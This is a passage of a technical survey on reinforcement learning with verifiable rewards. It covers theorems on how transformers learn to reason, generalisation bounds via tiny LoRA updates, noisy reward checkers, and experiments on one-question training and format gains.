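*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small transformer can learn a step-by-step method from final answers alone and then apply it to questions that need more steps. The input lists, in any order, the links of two chains of n points each, and then gives a starting point. The model must find the end of the chain that contains this point. It writes down one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward of 1 if the end is the right one. Guessing succeeds half the time. Questions that start near the end of a chain are easy because they take few steps.

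If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer all such questions in a single step, so the model has to write out intermediate points. The reward doesn't specify which ones. The model can walk straight along the chain or wander back and forth until it reaches the right end.

The theorems are about a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from other parts of its input. Before training, the transformer treats all points alike and slightly prefers stepping forward to stepping back. The key to the proof is that renaming the points changes neither the training distribution nor the initial transformer, so training can't make it treat one point differently from another. Everything it can learn is therefore described by three numbers, which determine how likely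 it is to step forward, step back or switch chains. Since every question uses the same three numbers, whatever the transformer learns from one question applies to all the others.

Whether the network learns anything depends on the easy training questions. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a share c of the training questions start within some constant number of steps of the end, then after a training time of order n²/(cε²), each step goes forward with probability at least 1 − ε from any starting point. If all the training questions start at least a fixed fraction of n away from the end, the network stays practically unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. The positive theorem also assumes that there are no training questions of intermediate difficulty, but training worked in experiments that included them.

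Easy questions matter because an untrained network sometimes jumps to a distant point. After a jump, the network is equally likely to reach either end, so the reward carries no information about the earlier steps. As an invented example, suppose each step has a 20% chance of being a jump and otherwise goes forward. The table shows what the network would gain by reducing that chance to 19%.

| Steps needed | Chance of no jump | Success rate | Gain from fewer jumps |
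|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 75.6% | 1.0 points |
| 14 | 4.4% | 52.2% | 0.4 points |
| 30 | 0.1% | 50.1% | 0.03 points |

The gradient measures the gain, which shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. On a 30-step question, about half the rollouts are correct, so GRPO computes large advantages, unlike in unanimous groups, where they are zero. But these advantages are almost unrelated to how the model reasoned.

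The symmetry is also the proof's main limitation, because it makes memorising particular questions impossible. The analysis uses exact average gradients, as if the supply of questions were unlimited. A gap between performance on training and held-out questions therefore cannot arise in this analysis.

In an appendix, Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of these simplifications. They trained a one-layer network from small random weights on sampled responses, with chains of 12 points. All training questions started at most four steps from the end, while the questions in three tests started up to 4, 8 or 11 steps away. The network solved every question in all three tests by walking straight along the chain. A network trained on all distances solved 99.3% and walked straight in 94.2% of cases. But the inputs always contained complete chains, so the longer questions were new only in where they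 started.

The researchers also trained two language models with GRPO on a related task. Each question was a shuffled list of equations for 15 variables with values 0 or 1, and the model had to work out the value of one variable. Difficulty was measured by depth, the number of equations in the longest chain leading to the answer. All 1,000 test questions had a depth of 14.

| Depth of training questions | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
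|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Training on the same kind of question as the test left both models near 50% accuracy, which is what guessing would give. Training on easier questions raised their accuracy above 90%, even when the training set had no question as deep as those in the test. Including easy questions still helped in a further comparison that kept the number of depths and the share of the hardest questions the same, so the greater variety of a mixture does not fully explain the gain. However, Ran-Milo and colleagues note that training only on very simple questions also fails to carry over to the hardest ones.

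### An implicit curriculum

Most training sets mix easy and hard questions in no particular order. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove that a model can still learn them from easy to hard, because progress on the easier ones makes the harder ones learnable. They call this an implicit curriculum.

The model gets a starting state and a list of L operations and must work out the final state, much like applying a list of shuffles to a deck of cards. There are d possible states, so a random guess is right with probability 1/d. Part of the network already carries out single operations almost perfectly and doesn't change during training. The attention layer has to learn which operation belongs to the current step, and at the start of training it weights all L operations equally.

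Questions with up to C_B operations are learnable on their own, where C_B is a constant that depends on the pretrained part. If every question has more than 2C_B operations, the initial gradient shrinks exponentially with L and training makes no progress. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because it corrects each step separately.

Huang and colleagues then mix several lengths in equal shares, each R times the one before. They measure the wait between 99% success at one length and the first 1% of success at the next. If R grows with d, so that the gaps between lengths are large, the wait is proportional to d^(C_B − 1), up to a common factor and logarithms. If R is a constant of at least 2, the wait is at most proportional to

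d^((1 − C_B/(C_B + R)) × C_B − 1)

For instance, if C_B were 4 and R were 2, the bound would grow only as the cube root of d, compared with d³ when the gaps are large. In both cases, success rises quickly once it becomes visible.

The difference arises because the attention layer has to divide its weight among all the operations in the list. Suppose that training on 10-operation questions has made the weight on the right operation 27 times that on any other. The right operation then gets 27/36, or 75%, of the total. On a question with 20 operations it gets 59%, up from 5% before training. With 1,000 operations it gets under 3%, so the answer is still a guess. Training on short questions continues to sharpen the attention after the model has mastered them, but this takes a long time to help with very long ones.

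The attention layer can apply what it learns from one question length to another because it matches steps to operations only by position labels, which short and long questions have in common. The training mix includes every length, so the theorem describes transfer between training questions, whereas Ran-Milo and colleagues prove success on questions harder than those in training.

The theory assumes that applying the operations in the wrong order almost never gives the right final state, so a reward nearly always indicates sound working on short questions. In real mathematics questions, flawed working leads to the right answer more often. Huang and colleagues nonetheless found the predicted pattern when they trained a language model to multiply N-digit numbers. The model improved steadily when the values of N in the training set were closely spaced, but when there were large gaps between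 them, it went for long periods without improving on the longer multiplications.

### Reweighting what the base model can do

The theories so far give reasons for transfer. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, argue that the base model limits how much RLVR can achieve. They use the same penalised objective as Chen, Li and Zou but apply it to whole responses. At the optimum, training multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor a = e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities. If the base model succeeds on a question with probability Q, the trained model succeeds with probability

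Qa / (1 − Q + Qa)

The odds of success are thus multiplied by a. If a = 20, success rises from 2% to 29%, from 18% to 81% and from 90% to 99%. The gain is largest when success starts near 18%, and smaller when it starts lower or higher. If Q is zero, it stays zero. Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO conservatively reweights the base model and cannot discover solutions entirely new to it.

At the values of β that developers use, the formula hardly limits how much the success rate can rise. With β = 0.001, a is e^1000, and a question with a one-in-a-billion chance of success would end up near 100%. In practice, sampling sets the limit, because such a question's own rollouts are all wrong and training on them doesn't improve its success rate.

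The theorem also leaves out transfer, because it assumes that training can set the probabilities for one question without affecting any other. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, accuracy on the longest questions starts at chance level and would stay there if the model trained on them alone. It ends near 100% because training on shorter questions improves the attention that questions of all lengths share. This still only reweights responses that were possible before, but the improvement could not be predicted from the base model's accuracy on the long questions.

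To test the role of pretraining, Ni and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to apply substitutions and rotations to short strings of characters. They used 67 million examples for pretraining, 2,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 1,000 for GRPO. The tests used more steps, longer strings, unfamiliar characters or new combinations of operations, and the researchers varied how much of this material the pretraining data contained. GRPO improved performance on the new kinds of question only if pretraining had covered them to some extent, and the gains were smaller the closer the base model already was to a perfect score.

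This seems to conflict with the network of Ran-Milo and colleagues, which had no pretraining and still solved questions with nearly three times as many steps as its training questions. The results probably differ because the tasks and networks were designed differently. That network had no information about positions and wrote one point at a time, so a longer walk required nothing new.

### Break-even difficulty

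In the formula of Ni and colleagues every question gains, unless its success probability is 0 or 1. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, examines a version in which some questions lose. Besides rewarding correct responses, training may sharpen the model's distribution by raising every response's probability to a power b and rescaling. If b is greater than 1, common responses gain at the expense of rare ones. In the simplest case, all questions then lie on one curve:

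log-odds after = b × log-odds before + c

The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), as before, and c reflects the strength of the reward. When b = 1, this is the formula of Ni and colleagues. When b is greater than 1, a question's success probability stays the same if its log-odds equal −c/(b − 1). Yang calls this probability the break-even difficulty. The success probability rises for questions that start above it and falls for those that start below it.

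If b = 1.8 and c = 2.4, the break-even log-odds are −2.4/0.8 = −3, which is a success probability of 4.7%. This b is close to the 1.81 that Yang first fitted to the model ProRL-1.5B and its base model, while the value of c is invented.

| Success before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.40 | 92% |
| 20% | −1.39 | −0.10 | 48% |
| 4.7% | −3.00 | −3.00 | 4.7% |
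| 1% | −4.60 | −5.87 | 0.3% |

Yang goes on to reject this account, which would imply that RLVR harms performance on every sufficiently hard question. The base model solved two competition problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each, but ProRL-1.5B solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. No single curve can produce both results, and Yang's statistical tests rejected a single curve in all 20 datasets, which covered several models and two subjects.

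When Yang allowed questions of equal difficulty to respond differently, the fitted slope b for ProRL-1.5B fell from 1.81 to 0.84. The slope was also below 1 for every other refitted pair, which means that hard questions gained on average. The losses were concentrated in a small minority of problems. On 33 of 1,060 problems, the base model succeeded at least once in 128 attempts but the trained model never did. The trained model usually repeated the same wrong answer on these problems.

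The theory can account for this if it includes how concentrated the wrong answers are, which the single curve leaves out. Suppose that b = 2 and that two questions each have one correct response with probability 10%. On the first, the remaining 90% belongs to a single wrong response. On the second, 90 wrong responses have 1% each. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives the correct response 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or 1.2%, on the first question, and 0.01/(0.01 + 0.009), or 53%, on the second. The reward then multiplies the odds of success on both by the same factor. Whether the chance of success rises therefore depends on how concentrated the wrong answers are as well as on the question's difficulty, and a single likely wrong answer can turn a gain into a loss.

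### Checkers that make mistakes

All these theories assume that the checker is right. Rad and colleagues ask what happens if it sometimes rejects correct responses (false negatives) or accepts wrong ones (false positives). Their answer depends on one number,

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

which has nothing to do with the success probability J_q despite the shared letter. A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0.

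A correct response gets a reward with probability 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong one with probability equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between the two is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so correct responses have an average advantage that is J/σ higher than that of wrong ones. If w is the probability of a wrong response and η the step size, then for a single question

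rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × w² (1 − w)²

Apart from the leading minus sign, only J can be negative on the right-hand side. Wrong responses die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, nothing changes on average.

For example, a checker that accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 30% of correct ones has J = 0.5. At a success rate of 50%, the model then learns at about half its normal speed. Rad and colleagues summarise this noise as changing the speed of learning but not its outcome, so the model still reaches full success. A checker that accepts 60% of wrong programs and rejects half of the correct ones has J = −0.1, and training with it makes the model worse.

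They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted rewards. Success on held-out programming questions rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. The theory covers only the training question, but the first-order formula for transfer suggests the same should happen on other questions. A negative J reverses the average step, so a step that would have helped with a related question hurts instead.

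The result assumes that the checker's errors are random, but real checkers often repeat the same mistake, as when a unit test misses a particular bug. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, J was positive at first because the checker accepted only one wrong answer per question. As the other wrong answers disappear, the accepted one makes up a growing share of the wrong answers that remain, so the false-positive rate approaches 1 and J approaches zero. Learning can then stall with the accepted wrong answer still in place, as it was when all the questions shared the same one.

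## Statistical bounds on success on new questions

Unlike the proofs for small transformers, statistical bounds don't depend on the details of the network or the task. If the training questions are a random sample from some distribution, these bounds guarantee that a model's success rate on new questions from that distribution is at least its success rate on the training questions minus a computable penalty. The penalty is thus an upper limit on the generalisation gap. The guarantee usually comes with 95% confidence, meaning that an unrepresentative sample of training questions makes it false at most one time in twenty.

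### Why the size of an update matters

If developers choose a model before anyone draws the questions, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the model's score is likely to exceed its true success rate. On m random questions, the chance that the score is more than t above the true rate is at most e^(−2mt²). With 456,000 questions, we can be 95% confident that the score is at most 0.2 percentage points too high.

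Training breaks this argument, because it selects a model for its success on those very questions. The remedy is to count how many different models training could have produced. If a file of C bits is enough to turn the base model into the trained one, there are at most 2^C possibilities. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is at most 2^C times the chance for a single model. Setting this to δ (0.05 for 95% confidence) and solving for t gives

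penalty = √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m))

The real bounds have a few more terms. As an illustration, the simplified formula gives these penalties for 456,000 training questions:

| Size of the file describing the update | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 (model chosen in advance) | 0.002 |
| 2 kilobytes | 0.11 |
| 10 megabytes | about 8 |

With a 2-kilobyte update, a model that solves 70% of the training questions would solve at least 59% of new ones. A penalty of 8 puts the lower bound below zero, which is uninformative because no success rate can be negative. Statisticians call such a bound vacuous. It means that this method can't rule out overfitting, not that the model has overfitted.

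The formula reflects how much an update can memorise. Storing a single bit about each of 456,000 questions takes 57 kilobytes. A 2-kilobyte update cannot store the answers, so any improvement it produces across the whole training set must come from something that many of the questions have in common.

### How small an update can be

Ordinary RLVR changes billions of parameters, far too many for a useful bound. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, but on an 8-billion-parameter model even its smallest setting has about 3 million parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, which trains far fewer. It breaks each weight matrix into its main directions and changes how these combine by adding a weighted sum of fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the coefficients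 of that sum, which many layers can share.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, and tested on separate questions. The table also shows results for supervised fine-tuning with updates of the same size.

| Trained parameters | After GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

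Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes. The simplified formula gives an update of that size a penalty of about 10 points with only 7,500 questions.

Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can work with so little because its signal is sparse but clean. With k rollouts and a binary reward, a question supplies at most k bits of useful information. A written solution contains much more information, but most of it is irrelevant to success, and supervised fine-tuning provides no way to separate the relevant parts from the rest.

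The gain on GSM8K depends heavily on the baseline. A second experiment, with harder training questions, uses a baseline from another paper, in which the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K. From that baseline, the rise to 91.8% with 13 parameters is under 4 points. The prompt or the scoring probably explains much of the difference between the baselines. But the average over six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion.

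Morris and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the model already has the knowledge and training changes only its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar questions. All these experiments were on mathematics, so other subjects may need larger updates.

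### A bound that allows for sampled answers

Lotfi, Finzi and Wilson (2023) computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language model pretraining, where a given model has a fixed loss on a given text. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to RLVR, where the reward also depends on which response the model samples.

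The possible error has two parts, one from having only m questions and the other from sampling only n responses to each. The second is harder to bound because the counting argument requires random data drawn independently of the model, but the distribution of responses changes with the model.

The Gumbel-max trick solves this problem. To choose the next token, a language model gives every possible token a score and then samples. One can get the same probabilities by adding an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and taking the token with the highest total. (At a sampling temperature other than 1, one first divides the scores by the temperature.) Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1. If the random numbers are −0.3 and 1.1, the totals are 1.7 and 2.1, so the second token is chosen. Over many draws, the first token is chosen 73% of the time, the same as in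 ordinary sampling.

The question, the random numbers and the update together now determine the whole response. The random numbers don't depend on the update, so one can treat them as part of the data, and the counting argument applies to them as it does to the questions. For binary rewards, the result is

success on new questions ≥ measured success − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

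This is a PAC-Bayes bound, which requires assigning a weight to every possible model before seeing the data. Here shorter descriptions get larger weights, so the descriptions of different updates can differ in length. The term 2 ln C accounts for marking where a description ends. With 64 responses per question, the penalty is multiplied by 1.125, so sampling the responses increases it by only an eighth.

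Answering all 456,285 mathematics questions 64 times would take 29 million responses. Zhu and colleagues instead scored a random sample of 4,096 questions, which adds 2.2 points to the penalty.

### Compressing the trained model

The bound depends on the final update but not on how anyone found it. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a large update first and compressed it afterwards, in three stages:

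1. They trained a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B with RLVR and a fairly large LoRA.
2. They trained a student, the same base model with TinyLoRA, to match the teacher's token probabilities on responses that the student itself had sampled. The student has 3,984 trainable numbers, 16 at each of 249 places in the network.
3. They rounded each of these numbers to one of five values and compressed the result.

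Training the student on the teacher's probabilities gives it a signal at every token instead of one reward per response. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small update directly with RLVR, without the teacher, the bound was 15% lower on average. When they replaced TinyLoRA with the smallest ordinary LoRA, the bound was vacuous no matter how coarsely they rounded.

They applied the method in four domains, including Text-to-SQL, which translates plain-language requests into database queries. The penalties below come from putting their published sizes into the full formula, including the 2.2 points for scoring a subsample.

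| Domain | Questions | Size of update | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

All four updates fit into a kilobyte. The penalties in the bound agree with the reported gap of 6 to 11 points between the student's measured accuracy and the bound. For Text-to-SQL, a separate calculation based on the three-valued training reward gives a lower bound of 56%. The student's measured accuracy was 64%, and the base model's was 4%.

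Compression lowers accuracy, and the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers'. In every domain except Text-to-SQL, distillation and rounding together lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, so the guarantee in those domains is roughly 14 points or more below the teacher's score. Finer rounding doesn't help. The researchers' blog post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, explains that extra precision lengthens the description faster than it improves accuracy, while rounding to one bit loses too much accuracy. The guarantee covers only the compressed student. The bound for the teacher, which is much closer to what developers normally deploy, is vacuous.

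The measured scores are also closer to held-out scores than the term "training success" suggests. Each of the two training stages ran for 200 steps with 64 questions per step. In mathematics, that is at most 25,600 different questions, or less than 6% of the dataset, so training never used most of the 4,096 questions that Zhu and colleagues scored. If they had scored only unused questions, the bound would not have needed a penalty for the size of the update. Their formula for questions drawn independently of the model gives a penalty of 2.4 points for a test of this size. A held-out test would therefore have given a stronger guarantee for the student, and also a guarantee for the teacher. The compression bound is more useful when questions are so scarce that developers want to train on all of them. It also gives a reason to expect transfer, because an update this small can't have memorised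 the training set.

### A bound based on learning curves

Yang and colleagues, who argued that a training step on one question moves every response to a similar question in the right direction, also derived a bound for questions without known answers. Their method, TRAPO, treats the majority answer among the rollouts for each of these unlabelled questions as correct. After each epoch it records every question's pass rate, the share of rollouts that give the correct or majority answer, and these rates form the question's learning curve. Of the unlabelled questions, it trains only on those whose curves resemble the average curve of a reference set, which initially contains the labelled questions. It measures resemblance by the cosine between the two lists of pass rates, and the divergence is 1 minus that cosine.

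According to Theorem A.13, the error on the unlabelled distribution is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than the sum of these terms:

| Term | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| Error on the m labelled questions | Failures in training |
| B √(ln(4/δ) / (2m)) | The limited number of labelled questions |
| α × average divergence | Learning curves that differ from the reference |
| L (1 − average vote share + √(ln(2n/δ) / (2G))) | Wrong majority answers on n questions with G rollouts each |
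| λ′ | Remaining differences between the two sets of questions |

B is the largest possible loss, and L limits how much the loss can change with the answer. The constants α and λ′ have no stated values, so the theorem gives no number to compare with those of Zhu and colleagues. But the square root in the fourth term is 0.85 for 3,000 unlabelled questions with 8 rollouts each, as in one of the experiments. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and L is also 1, that part alone almost makes the bound vacuous.

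To support the approach, Yang and colleagues report that unlabelled questions whose curves were closer to the reference had much higher accuracy, with the top 10% outperforming the bottom 10% by over 40%. The correlation remained strong when they computed the curves from majority votes instead of true answers. At least for the curves based on true answers, part of the correlation follows from how the measures are defined, because a question that the model never solves has a pass rate of zero in every epoch and therefore both low similarity and low accuracy. The correlation shows that the curves help to pick out questions with reliable majority answers, but not that training on the labelled questions caused the success on the others.

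### Where the proof fails

The theorem depends on Proposition A.11, which uses the divergence between learning curves to limit how different the labelled and unlabelled questions can be. The proof needs to show that questions with similar curves have aligned gradients, but the lemma it relies on shows only that questions whose gradients are closely aligned throughout training have similar curves. Yang and colleagues infer alignment from similar curves and call this step a contrapositive, but it is the converse, which doesn't follow from the lemma. The contrapositive is that if two questions' curves differ, their gradients were not closely aligned throughout training.

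The converse can fail, as the earlier example with two methods for finding the highest common factor shows. As training on question q raises the probability of method A from 50% to 70% and then 90%, success on q rises from 60% to 68% to 76%. Success on question t, where A works badly, falls from 45% to 39% to 33%. The two gradients point in opposite directions, yet the cosine between the pass-rate curves is 0.98, above the threshold of 0.4 that TRAPO used to accept a question in its main experiments. The cosine is usually high whether a question improves or gets worse, because pass rates are never negative.

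In an appendix to the same paper, Yang and colleagues tried matching each unlabelled question to the single most similar labelled one. They found the selection unstable because easy, medium and hard questions can all have similar curves.

During TRAPO's warm-up phase, only labelled questions update the model, so if the true pass rate on an unlabelled question rises by more than chance, the rise is transfer by definition. Comparing the changes in pass rates would capture this better than the cosine between whole pass-rate curves, which mostly misses it.

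Two other steps in the proof fail. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to the labelled questions as if the model had been chosen before they were drawn, but the model was trained on them. Zhu and colleagues' bound includes the size of the update for this reason. The proof also treats the vote share as an estimate of the chance of a correct answer. If all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, the vote share is 100%, but the chance of a correct answer may be close to zero. The bound therefore shrinks even when the model becomes more confident in wrong answers, which is the failure TRAPO's labelled questions are meant to prevent.

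### Shifted questions and the base model

Even a sound bound of this kind covers only new questions from the training distribution. If the questions are harder or come from another source, the training score provides no guarantee about them. Success on a new distribution can be bounded directly using a set of checkable questions from it, but the result is an ordinary test score with a margin of error. Zhu and colleagues computed such bounds for models trained on one of their four domains and tested on another. The bound was above the base model's score in nine of the twelve pairs, but for training on Text-to-SQL and testing on mathematics it was about 4 points below.

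The calculation also treats the base model as independent of the training questions. The source collection for the mathematics dataset appeared in 2024 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026, so pretraining may have included some of those questions. If so, the model could do better on them than on new ones, and the size of the update wouldn't reflect the difference.

A bound on success is also not enough to show that training improved the model, since an unchanged model has the smallest penalty. That requires an upper limit on the base model's success as well. Zhu and colleagues found that their bounds were 9 to 51 points higher than the base model's measured accuracy. That accuracy was measured on 4,096 questions and has a margin of error of about 2 points, so even the smallest gap would remain after allowing for it. It is less clear what the model learned. In Text-to-SQL, a query without the required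 tags counts as a failure, and a base score of 4% suggests that much of the gain came from learning the format.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns only from final answers may need exponentially many reward checks to reduce error on new questions significantly below the base model's. The difficulty arises on questions where the base model does little better than guessing uniformly among all possible responses. A small update can therefore have a tight guarantee and still bring no improvement if the base model succeeds so rarely that training has nothing to reinforce.

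## Experiments that vary the number and kind of training questions

A model can improve on new questions because it learned something from the training questions, or because training made it use abilities it already had. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by removing most of the training questions, or the correct answers, and measuring how much of the gain on held-out questions remains. In Qwen models, the open-weight family used in most of these studies, much of the gain on standard mathematics benchmarks remained, but most of the gain on logic puzzles disappeared.

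### Training on one question

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single question. To choose it, they first trained the model on 1,209 competition-style questions and ranked these by how much its success on each varied between epochs. In the top-ranked question, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed, and a wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet. The task is to find the wind speed that exerts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The correct answer is the cube root of 2048, about 12.70 miles per hour, but the dataset lists 12.8.

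The base model could already do this. Of its 128 sampled responses, 57.8% gave 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% gave 12.8, the answer that earned a reward.

Each training step used 128 copies of the question, with 8 rollouts per copy. Training on the sail question raised accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on a geometry question from the same collection raised it to 73.6%, the same score as training on all 1,209 questions. Wang and colleagues report one run per setting and chose each run's checkpoint by its average score on six test benchmarks. Choosing checkpoints by test score makes all the trained scores somewhat too high. The standard error of each MATH500 score is about 2 points, so the trained models are indistinguishable on that test.

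The table gives the six-benchmark average for several base models. The single question is always the one about the sail.

| Base model | Before | 1 question | 4 questions | 1,209 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 49.1 |
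| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

Training on one question produced about 95% of the gain from the full set on the first model, but only about 60% on the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to write long solutions. Even the full set improved the Llama model only a little.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of 14 questions, and all 14 raised its accuracy on MATH500. Twelve of them raised it by 28 to 38 points. The other two, one with a wrong label and one that was too hard, almost never produced a reward but still raised accuracy by 18 and 9 points respectively.

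Accuracy often didn't rise most on test questions from the same subject as the training question, as it should have if the model had learned a method from that question. Training on one number theory question raised number theory accuracy from 24.2% to 58.1%, while training on a precalculus question raised it to 82.3%.

### How much of the gain is format

Before training, 59.6% of the model's responses to MATH500 contained a boxed final answer, which the scoring program looks for. After 60 steps of training on the sail question, 97.4% did. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 69.8% over those 60 steps, and then only to 74.0% by step 1,860.

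To isolate this effect, Wang and colleagues rewarded every response from which the checker could extract an answer, right or wrong. Training on the sail question with this reward raised the MATH500 score to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when they rewarded only the labelled answer. The model could therefore achieve about four fifths of the gain without any information about which answers were right. For the average score across six benchmarks, the share was two thirds.

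The model learned more than where to put its answer, though. When a second language model graded the responses from before training and accepted correct answers whether boxed or not, accuracy was 35.8%, almost the same as under the scoring program. So the unboxed responses mostly contained no correct answer. Many responses ended in repetition, including about 40% of those on MATH500, and learning to finish a response was probably a large part of the gain.

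Prompting without training produced some of the same improvement. A prompt containing the sail question and a solution the model had written raised MATH500 accuracy to 59.0%. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same prompt raised accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% reached by training on the question.

The reward still mattered, as a comparison of labels for the sail question shows. These scores are the best on MATH500 at any checkpoint.

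| Label | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 12.8 (the dataset's answer) | 74.8% |
| 12.7 (the correct answer) | 73.4% |
| A large number that the model never gave | 64.4% |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gave it) | 57.0% |

With the unreachable label, the reward was always zero, so only the drift penalty, weight decay and an entropy bonus affected training. The entropy bonus encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens. Training with this bonus alone reached 63.4%. Compared with that result, rewarding sound solutions raised the score by about 10 points, and rewarding a wrong answer lowered it by about 7.

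Reducing the training question to its last step, "calculate the cube root of 2048", lowered the result to 65.4%, no better than with the format reward. Wang and colleagues suggest that the full question helps because it requires several kinds of step, which gives the model more to explore.

### Gains after the model has solved the training question

Success on the training question approached 100% within 100 steps, but scores on held-out questions kept rising. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalisation. With the sail question, the six-benchmark average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry question, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Step 1,540 was the checkpoint that scored best on the tests, so part of the 3.4-point gain may be due to selection.

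Groups with only correct rollouts give no learning signal, but Wang and colleagues point out that the entropy bonus keeps responses varied enough that a few still fail. At a success rate of 99.5%, for example, about 4% of groups of eight contain a failure. That is about five of the 128 groups in each step, and these still update the model. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150.

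They tentatively suggest that the bonus pushes the model to try new ways of writing solutions, while the reward on the training question penalises changes that make an existing solution wrong, but they haven't tested this directly. Late in training, the model overfitted the sail question, and its responses to that question turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation. Its responses to test questions remained readable, and it kept its gains on them, with accuracy on MATH500 still at 74%.

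### From 1,000 to 45,000 labelled questions

Yang and colleagues compared TRAPO, the method for training on partly labelled data, with ordinary supervised runs. In those runs, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on different amounts of OpenR1-Math, a large set of mathematics questions, and tested it on six benchmarks. They report one score per setting.

| Labelled questions | Average of six | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
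|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 43.6 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 39.4 | 80.2 | 14.2 |
| 4,000 | 43.1 | 80.6 | 19.6 |
| 45,000 | 45.5 | 84.4 | 25.1 |

On average, the first 1,000 training questions raised scores by 20.4 points, the next 3,000 by 3.7 and the last 41,000 by 2.4. On AIME 2024, however, only 2.7 of the 13.6 points gained came from the first 1,000 questions. Scores on such a small test are uncertain, but a larger training set may matter more for hard questions.

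The low starting score exaggerates what the first 1,000 labels contributed. The developers' own instruction-tuned version of the model averaged 37.6. Training on all 45,000 questions without labels, using the model's own confidence as the reward, reached 38.3. Compared with that label-free score, 1,000 labels add about 1 point, 4,000 add 5 and 45,000 add 7. Returns per question still diminish, but there is no large initial jump. The label-free run may have taught the model more than format, because confident answers are often correct.

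Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same weakness in most of the seven reinforcement-learning papers they examined, including the one-question study. These papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than the developers' releases or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the untrained model's correctly measured score. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could produce much of the improvement without training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that even the official chat template, the standard formatting around a question, sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models.

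The length of training can also distort such comparisons, because with a fixed number of steps, a model sees each question less often as the dataset grows. In *Learning from Less* (2026), accuracy on a counting task fell once the model trained on more than 100 questions of mixed difficulty, but rewards on the validation questions were still rising when training stopped. Training on 100 questions of mixed difficulty worked as well as training on 500 easy ones.

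*CUA-Gym* (2026) trained a model to operate a computer, and more training tasks clearly helped. Three runs, with 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, all started from a score of about 53% on the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. The runs with more tasks scored higher throughout training, and the largest run showed no sign of levelling off.

### Random and wrong rewards

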